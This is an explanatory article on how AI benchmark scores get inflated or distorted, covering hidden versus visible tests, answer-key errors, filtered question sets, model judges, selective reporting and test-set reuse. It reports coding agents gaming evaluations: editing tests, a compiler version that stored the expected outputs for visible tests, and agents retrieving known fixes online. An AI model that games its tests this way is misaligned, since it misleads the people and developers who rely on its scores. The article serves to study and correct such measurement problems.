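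These rates don't translate directly into inflated scores, because a model has less need to exploit the tests when it can solve the task. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated passes on impossible tasks, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks, since seeing the tests legitimately helps a programmer. Exploiting tests affects scores most when agents can see the tests or when a benchmark contains faulty test cases.

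SpecBench measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of a whole program. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. The agent gets a full specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature each. Hidden tests check the features in combination, as the specification requires. Each task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests. The gap is the percentage of visible tests the agent's program passes minus the percentage of hidden tests it passes.

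Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, widens by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in code size, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a version that stored the right outputs for the visible tests and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the second one.

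Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, meaning that the agent met the measure but not its purpose. But an honest programmer could leave the same faults, because combining features is hard. Their follow-up supports this. When they added tests that combined features to the visible set, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points, and several others barely moved. The visible score overstates how well a program works by the same amount whether the agent cheated or built something fragile.

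An agent with internet access may be able to look up a solution instead of writing one. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed, and many of the fixes are public. Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, used a model to examine 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix rather than working it out. When Cursor reran the benchmark with a stricter harness that removed the projects' later history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

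Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the original 87.1 points (63%), but the score fell by only 14.1, so the model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without the fix. This estimate is rough because the stricter harness may also have blocked legitimate help. Programmers do use the internet for some of their work, but an employer with a new bug has no published fix to find, so the 73.0% is the better guide to how well the model would fix new bugs.

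Retrieval also exaggerated progress between models. With both models at their maximum settings, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, by 14.8 points under the standard harness and by 6.0 under the strict one. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark when Cursor restricted access, and OpenAI's GPT models generally had smaller gaps between the two harnesses than Opus 4.8. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt, since models tried to find the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping.

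Cursor has an interest in these results because it competes with Anthropic's coding products and promotes its own private benchmark. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the company probably didn't choose which results to publish to make itself look good.

Restricting access to tests can also affect some models more than others, because models exploit tests in different ways. In another SWE-bench version of *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 passed 54% of the impossible tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. More than 79% of the Claude models' exploits were edits to the tests, so making the tests read-only is particularly effective against those models. GPT-5 used a wider mix of methods, some of which work without editing any tests. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 rarely exploited the tests, so models from the same company can behave very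 differently.

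## How benchmarks are built and graded

Benchmark designers define an ability, choose items that require it, write the answers, set a grading rule and combine the grades into one number. Each step can bias the score, even if the model has never seen the questions and does not exploit the grader.

*Measuring what Matters* examines how builders usually carry out these steps. Its team started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut those to 522. From these, 29 specialists picked 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one, then answered 21 questions about each. When the team reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers a second time, the two sets of answers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement),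 so the percentages from the review are approximate.

### Defining the ability

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of these definitions contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark measures the intended ability.

A loose definition of the ability being tested tends to make a score look more impressive than it is, because the tasks, like those in GLUE, are usually narrower than the name suggests. The GSM8K word problems, for instance, are meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning", but solving 95% of them shows only that a model can do school arithmetic in several steps.

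Auxiliary demands, by contrast, can lower scores. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, at least some answers had to follow a fixed structure, such as JSON format, so a model could lose the point for a misplaced bracket. The review recommends testing formatting separately or allowing retries.

### Choosing the items

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, all the items came from easily obtained material, and another 27.0% relied partly on it. Using such material can bias scores unintentionally. For example, contestants in the AIME mathematics competition may not use calculators, so its problems use numbers that work out neatly. A benchmark made of AIME problems will overstate how well a model handles awkward numbers.

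Some builders deliberately choose items that current models get wrong. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They wanted a harder test because leading models were scoring above 90% on popular ones such as MMLU. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%.

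Those scores were low by design, because the organisers rejected questions that the model answered correctly. For example, suppose a model always answers 500 of 1,000 submitted questions correctly and has a 20% chance on each of the others. It would score about 60% on the whole collection. The organisers try each question on the model once and reject the roughly 600 it gets right. The model still has a 20% chance on each of the remaining 400, so its published score is about 20%.

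A second model that is equally good, but strong on different questions, would do better on those 400 because nobody had removed the questions it could answer. The filter therefore puts the models used in it at a disadvantage, and scores may have risen at first partly because newer models weren't used in the filter. The exam can still measure progress, and it is hard enough to leave plenty of room for scores to rise, but o1's score of 8% is a poor estimate of how often it could answer expert questions in general.

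### Answer keys

When benchmark builders keep only the questions that models fail, they also select for mistakes in the answer key. If the listed answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question is kept. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 80% of the rest. The builders would keep 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. Unless human reviewers catch the faulty questions, their share rises from 5% to about 21%.

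Several checks of Humanity's Last Exam found similar error rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 multi-step physics questions and found that 16 reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, in an analysis cited in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) presents a corrected version, on which eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had a faulty question or answer.

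Wrong answers in the key do most harm to the scores of good models. If a share w of the key is wrong, and a model that would solve a share p of the questions never happens to match a wrong answer, then

expected score = (1 − w)p

Errors in the answer key lower a model's score in proportion to the share of questions it could solve. With 16% of the key wrong, a model that could solve 90% of the questions loses about 14 points, while one that could solve 10% loses less than 2. Leaked questions, by contrast, add most to the scores of weak models.

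Even careful builders make such mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours or days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model submits a short program that returns its answer for automatic grading. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in June that an audit had addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of an original 350.

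Every model scored higher on the corrected version, though the ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. If every error had made the expected answer impossible to reach, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, because a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem means.

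Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two earlier corrections, both in January 2026. In one case, the grader was wrong, and five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had in fact solved the problem. In the other, the problem contained a mistake, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch AI corrected it. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points, at a time when Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%.

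Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so researchers look for ways to find the faulty ones quickly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) sorts faults into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading errors, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Truong and Koyejo used statistics to pick out questions that unusually many models got wrong, then used a language model to generate a possible explanation for each. Stanford (2025) reports that 84% of the questions flagged in nine benchmarks were flawed. Corrections can change rankings. In one example, revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place. An overly strict grader may lower the scores of only the models that tend to use a certain format, while a wrong key lowers the score of every model that would have solved the question.

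Using models to search for errors in an answer key introduces a bias, because the search finds only errors where the models disagree with the key. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Yue and Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong answers in the key among 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). If the models repeat a mistake in the key, perhaps because it was in their training data or reflects a common misconception, the question is not disputed and the models keep earning points for a wrong answer. Correcting only the disputed questions raises scores without removing this inflation.

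### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 81.3% graded at least some items by exact match. Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead, because two correct programs can look very different. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are issues that the programmers of 12 Python projects had already resolved. The programmers' tests include some that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct change, and others that already pass and should still pass afterwards. The agent receives the issue description and the code but not the tests, and it gets credit only if its change, called a patch, passes all of them.

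The programmers wrote these tests to check their own patch, not to judge other people's. The tests can reject a correct patch, which lowers an agent's score, or accept a faulty one, which raises it. Two audits in early 2026 each looked for one of these errors.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the benchmark rejects correct solutions. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older version and keeping those without obvious faults. The new audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82.

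In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One task was to fix a tool that draws diagrams of programs but ignored the data types programmers had declared. The project's own patch added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a patch that fixes the diagrams without it fails before the tests check what the patch does. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't mention. One patch to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the agent's instructions describe only one.

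The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a capable model had trouble with them, and tasks that reject correct work are bound to cause such trouble. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. o3 could consistently solve the other 362, so their tests must accept at least some reasonable patches.

OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction, caused by the training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. While working on it, the model wrote that Django, the web software involved, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Its training data had evidently included the software's later history.

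To test whether other models had also memorized tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the real patch and vary its approach, and a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original patch, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the corrected line of code when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit does not show how much memorization raises the overall score. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved account for 6.2 points, though it may have solved some of them by guessing correctly.

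These two errors could roughly cancel out in a model's total score but would still distort comparisons between models. A skilled programmer who has never seen the original patch can fail a task because of a hidden requirement, while a model that remembers the patch can pass. Once leading models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, differences in their scores depend increasingly on the unfair ones. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

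The second audit looked for faulty patches that the tests had accepted. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to strengthen the tests in two stages. They first identified the lines of code relevant to each fix and added tests for any that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write subtly wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added more tests to reject those that also passed the strengthened tests. The new tests rejected about a fifth (2,184 of 11,041) of the previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents.

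The 30 agents lost an average of 14.56 points, and the leader fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues found that 46% used the wrong logic and 29% fixed only part of the problem. The rest mishandled data types or extreme values.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. One task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The function accepts only text, so the project's patch converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test tries other values, such as a whole number, and rejects those patches. The task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords of other types, so OpenAI's reviewers might have said that the new test checks for something nobody asked for, though a careful programmer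 might well have included the conversion. Yu and colleagues took precautions, such as loosening tests that rejected correct but differently written patches, but some of the 2,184 rejections could still be mistakes.

Taken at face value, the two audits give a range for the leading agent's true score. The agent passed 394 of the 500 tasks under the original tests and 311 under the stronger ones, but the second count still excludes correct patches that the original tests rejected. If there were no such patches, the agent solved 62.2% of the tasks. If it wrote a correct patch for each of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks and got credit for none of them, it solved 393 tasks, or 78.6%. Its published score of 78.8% could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 16.6 points too high, and the audits can't narrow this further. The range also doesn't account for solutions the agent remembered, or for whether a project's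 maintainers would accept its code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, although agents have since looked up many of its fixes online. Its tests may be no better than those in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 64.7% of a sample of 150 tasks, compared with 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. DeepSWE uses graders written by hand for each task. According to Epoch AI, they check what a program does rather than how it is written. This should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`, but a hand-written grader can still miss a bug.

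### Model judges and test settings

Exact matching and software tests are little use for grading an essay or a piece of advice, so 17.1% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* had a language model grade at least some answers. A model judge can have a lasting preference for the style of particular systems, and adding more questions doesn't average this out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the problem with 350,000 judgments. As the number of questions grows, the reliability of scores from a single judge approaches a ceiling:

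maximum reliability = Vs / (Vs + Vj)

Vs is the variance that comes from real differences between systems, and Vj is the variance that comes from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was about 0.80 for judges drawn from six current models and 0.60 for a wider group that included a deliberately weak judge. The ceiling rises with more judges but not with more questions.

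Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers, instead of giving a mark out of five, raised the ceiling to 0.99. It also introduced a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is larger than the typical improvement of about 7 points in 53 published comparisons that Anand collected. An evaluator can remove most of this effect by showing every pair in both orders.

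The settings for a test run also affect its score, even when the questions and the grader stay the same. The Decoder reports that in a comparison by Epoch AI, one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools, moved the score by up to 11 points. Limits on computation can also hide ability. In November 2025, Epoch AI allowed models ten times as much text per FrontierMath problem because they were increasingly reaching the limit.

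### Turning many answers into one number

The last step is to summarise the results, and different summaries of the same answers can give very different scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that should be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill with small changes to the wording or the picture. The Google team gave each question six times to each of 18 models, without tools.

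The usual measure is the average success rate on a single try, which was between 96% and 98% for the top five models. A stricter measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

Some drop is inevitable. If a model succeeds with probability p on every try, and the tries are independent, then

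probability of success on all k tries = pᵏ

When the probability of success on each try, p, is 97%, the probability of succeeding on every try is 89% for 4 tries and 61% for 16. The table compares the results of seven models with the formula's predictions.

| Model | Single try | All 4 tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family | 16 tries predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
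| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did much better than the formula predicts because their failures were concentrated on a few questions. Consider a model that always fails on 3% of questions and always succeeds on the rest. Its single-try score is also 97%, but repeating a question doesn't lower its score. If the questions it fails are spread randomly, the model answers every question correctly in about 0.97⁴ of the families, or 89%. Real models fall between this case and the one the formula assumes. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong every time, and half to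 questions that it got right only on some tries.

Occasional failures lower a model's score sharply under the stricter summary. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-try score on that question is 83%. Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance of four successes by counting the ways to pick four of the six tries. There are 15, and only 5 avoid the failure, so the estimate is 33%. They then multiply this figure by those for the other three questions in the family.

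The choice of questions also affects these scores. The team kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models failed it at least once, so an unfiltered set of equally simple questions would probably produce higher scores. This filter is less unfair to particular models than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting questions.

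People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people tried the first question in each family, with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the team kept the families in which at least three answered correctly. On the 136 questions kept, 90.8% of individual answers were right, which is lower than the single-try score of any of the top 12 models. All four people were right on 86 of those questions, or 63%. On the larger set before selection, 80.3% of individual answers were right. Nobody tested whether one person could answer all four questions in a family correctly four times over. The 86% is therefore evidence that the best models are not fully reliable on simple tasks, but not that people are more reliable.

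A single average also hides that people and models find different tasks hard. On the original candidate questions, people did best on visual tasks and worst on mathematics and procedures. Models did the reverse, and 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading a picture. A company that wants to check photographs of deliveries would learn more from the visual score than from the total. Claude Fable 5.2 had 16 successes in a row on 62.4% of the visual families and 83.3% of the mathematical ones.

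The grading rules affect the total too. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers, and a check of those it marked wrong suggested that about 3% might be defensible. The check did not cover answers marked correct, so it could not reveal wrong answers that had earned credit. Kelly and colleagues also count a refusal to answer as a failure. If they had counted refusals as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on the strict measure instead of 63.0%. Their rule makes sense for a customer who needs an answer, but a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have read the picture.

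How many successes in a row to require depends on the target tasks. The strict score is more relevant if a program has to read 16 labels and one mistake spoils the whole shipment, while the single-try score is a better guide for someone who asks a single question. A benchmark may also report how often a model succeeds at least once in several tries. With four tries per question, the top five models did so on 97% to 98% of questions. That score is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right.

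## Selective reporting, and whether rankings survive it

Besides picking the best of several answers, a developer can train several versions of a model, test them all and publish the highest score. Even if each version is tested honestly, the published score will be too high on average, because the highest-scoring version probably had some luck.

### The best of N

Suppose N versions of a model all have the same true score, μ, and the test measures each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard error is σ. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one version scores below μ + xσ. The highest score is below that level only if all N scores are, so

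probability that the highest score is below μ + xσ = Φ(x)ᴺ

With 27 versions, this probability reaches one half when x is about 1.95. The average of the highest score is slightly above that midpoint:

expected highest score = μ + e(N) × σ

Here e(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Versions tested (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
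|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in standard errors, e(N) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

A developer who publishes only the highest score from 27 equally good versions overstates their quality by about two standard errors. Most of this bias comes from the first few versions. A longer test reduces the bias because it has a smaller standard error.

In practice the versions differ, so testing them helps the developer find a better one. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's measured score exceeds the average version's by e(N) × √(τ² + σ²) on average, and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With 27 versions and both τ and σ equal to 10 points, the winner appears to lead the average version by 28 points but is only 14 points better.

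### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names while people vote, and turns the votes into scores on a scale where

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for images. Google tested 10, and the small company Reka tested one. The researchers found no private tests by university laboratories.

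To see how much a second entry could raise a score by luck, the team entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

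LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy published in March 2024. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes arrive. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily.

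The objection to the simulation is a good one. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and much of that spread could come from real differences in quality. The overlapping margins, however, don't refute the complaint about selection. The copies were identical, so the gap between them had to be noise, and a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. The margins reported for the two copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. The inflated score would predict winning only 53% of votes against an equally good model, but it could move a model past several others in the ranking.

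Votes cast after a version is selected reduce the bias from choosing one with a lucky score. If a model's score rests on 3,000 votes from before the selection and 3,000 from after it, about half the original bias remains. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

Collecting more votes does not correct voters' preference for answers that are more pleasing but no better. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well in the Arena. Companies that enter many models also collect more of the users' prompts, which they can train on. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in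 a model's further training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and has a language model judge the answers, so the result does not show an equal gain with human voters.

Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this. Cohere had complained that its models appeared too rarely in the contests, which led to the study.

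A promoted score can also come from a different model than the one released, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta promoted it with a high Arena score earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version released for download ranked far lower when the organisers added it. More votes for the experimental version would have made its score more precise without showing how the released version would rank.

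### Choosing which benchmarks to show

Developers can also test one model on many benchmarks and publish only the favorable results. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but the gap between them varies from benchmark to benchmark with a standard deviation of 4 points. If each developer publishes only results from benchmarks on which its own model leads, each will report an average lead of about 3 points. Both sets of results will be accurate, but they will rank the models in opposite orders.

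*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks that 11 developers featured when they announced new models in 2025. The 139 releases featured 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were each used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, appeared in fewer than half the releases. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI accounted for 10 of these.

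Developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of announcements presented LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agentic work, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Criticism of a benchmark had little visible effect on its use. For example, more than 60% of mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported errors in its chemistry and biology answers.

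These figures show that developers have plenty of room to choose which results to report, but not how much this inflates their scores, because outsiders don't know which results they left out. Some of the variety in benchmarks has ordinary causes. A model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for models released earlier that year. Baack and colleagues also excluded the longer technical documents where developers often report more results.

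### Many researchers, one test set

A research field can select for luck even if nobody hides a result. Thousands of researchers try ideas on the same test set, keep those that raise the score and build on one another's successes. If they chose their models without looking at earlier results, selection would inflate the best score only slightly. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 pictures, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, and the best of a million equally good models would score about 1 point above its true accuracy.

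In theory, using earlier results can do far more damage. On a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, someone who sees only their exact total score could change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After about 10,000 submissions, they would have the complete answer key and a perfect score without learning anything about the subject.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether something like this had happened in image recognition. They built a new test set of 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and one of 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They took the pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Both benchmarks had by then been in heavy use for about a decade.

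Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. On ImageNet, a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old pictures, the later models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the equivalent figure for CIFAR-10 was about 1.7 points.

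The drop could come from fitting to the old test, differences between the old and new pictures, or sampling error. Sampling error accounts for at most about 1 percentage point with 10,000 pictures. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the new pictures being slightly harder, because scores returned nearly to their original level when they used only the easiest pictures they had collected. Small choices in selecting pictures therefore changed accuracy as much as about five years of research had.

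Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner check because it usually splits each competition's test data into two parts at random. Competitors see their score on one part each time they submit, but see their scores on the other only when the competition ends. In 29 of 34 competitions scored by accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions, the average difference between the two scores was within about 2 points, and the average score was as likely to be higher on one part as on the other. The five exceptions had very small test sets, too few human subjects or a split that wasn't properly random. One competition had no noticeable gap even after more than 35,000 submissions.

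This is strong evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set does little harm. But the competitors saw only their scores, so the evidence doesn't apply to a language model that had the questions and answers in its training data.

### Do rankings carry over?

Measurement bias cancels out of a comparison if it is the same for both models:

measured lead of A over B = true lead + (A's bias − B's bias)

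On ImageNet, all the models lost a similar amount of accuracy on the new pictures, so their ranking hardly changed. Hardt bases his defence of benchmarks on results like this. He accepts many of the critics' complaints, and in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". But he holds that researchers could still use flawed tests to tell which methods were better.

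Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this idea with ImageNot, a dataset made to be as unlike ImageNet as possible at the same scale. It also has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, but none of the categories are in ImageNet. A program chose the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with definitions of the categories. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a network could tell which one a picture came from with 97% accuracy.

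Earlier studies mostly tested models trained on ImageNet on other images. Salaudeen and Hardt instead trained nine network designs from the past decade from scratch on ImageNot. They knew what ranking to expect, and could have produced it by tuning any network that did worse than expected until it improved. To prevent this, they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance and adjusted the same few settings for each.

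The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the relative gains also matched. The best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark should mainly rank models reliably, and that this may not require clean labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that ImageNet rankings stay largely the same under different metrics, such as when a model may make five guesses instead of one.

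The experiment compares designs that had the same training data and tuning effort. A language-model leaderboard compares finished products whose developers chose their own data, usually in secret, so their biases may be very different. Giving models equal practice before a test moved one of them 21 places, and the ERNIE model ranked first or last of four depending on how the scoring treated leaked questions. Unequal selection can also reverse a ranking. If a company has 27 identical versions of a model, each with a true Arena score of 1,200 and a standard error of 11 points, and publishes only the best result, that result will average about 1,222. The company will then rank above a rival that enters a better model once and scores 1,210.

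Rankings can also fail when the new task is very different. Ke, Ellsworth, Banerjee and colleagues adapted networks trained on ImageNet to read X-rays. According to the newsletter article *ImageNet performance no panacea*, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate with their performance on the X-rays. Salaudeen and Hardt note that rankings also carry over less reliably to some small, older picture collections. The nine designs in their own study were mostly major advances, and a ranking of nearly equal models is much more fragile.

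Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how often each system makes mistakes. A researcher choosing between two network designs may need only the order, but a post office deciding whether to trust a digit reader needs to know how many envelopes it will misdirect.

### Do private test sets help?

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret to prevent leaks does not seem to protect it from saturation, the point at which it can no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks. They counted 29 as highly saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks.

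Their measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected noise:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as they spread out. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or more, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise as if a test with n questions had only √n.

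That choice makes many benchmarks look more saturated than an ordinary calculation would. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 87% on 2,500 questions. The index is 0.80, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated, even though the gap is 3.3 times the usual standard error and would rarely arise by chance. When the team used the full number of questions instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% remained in the same category out of five. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on the method.

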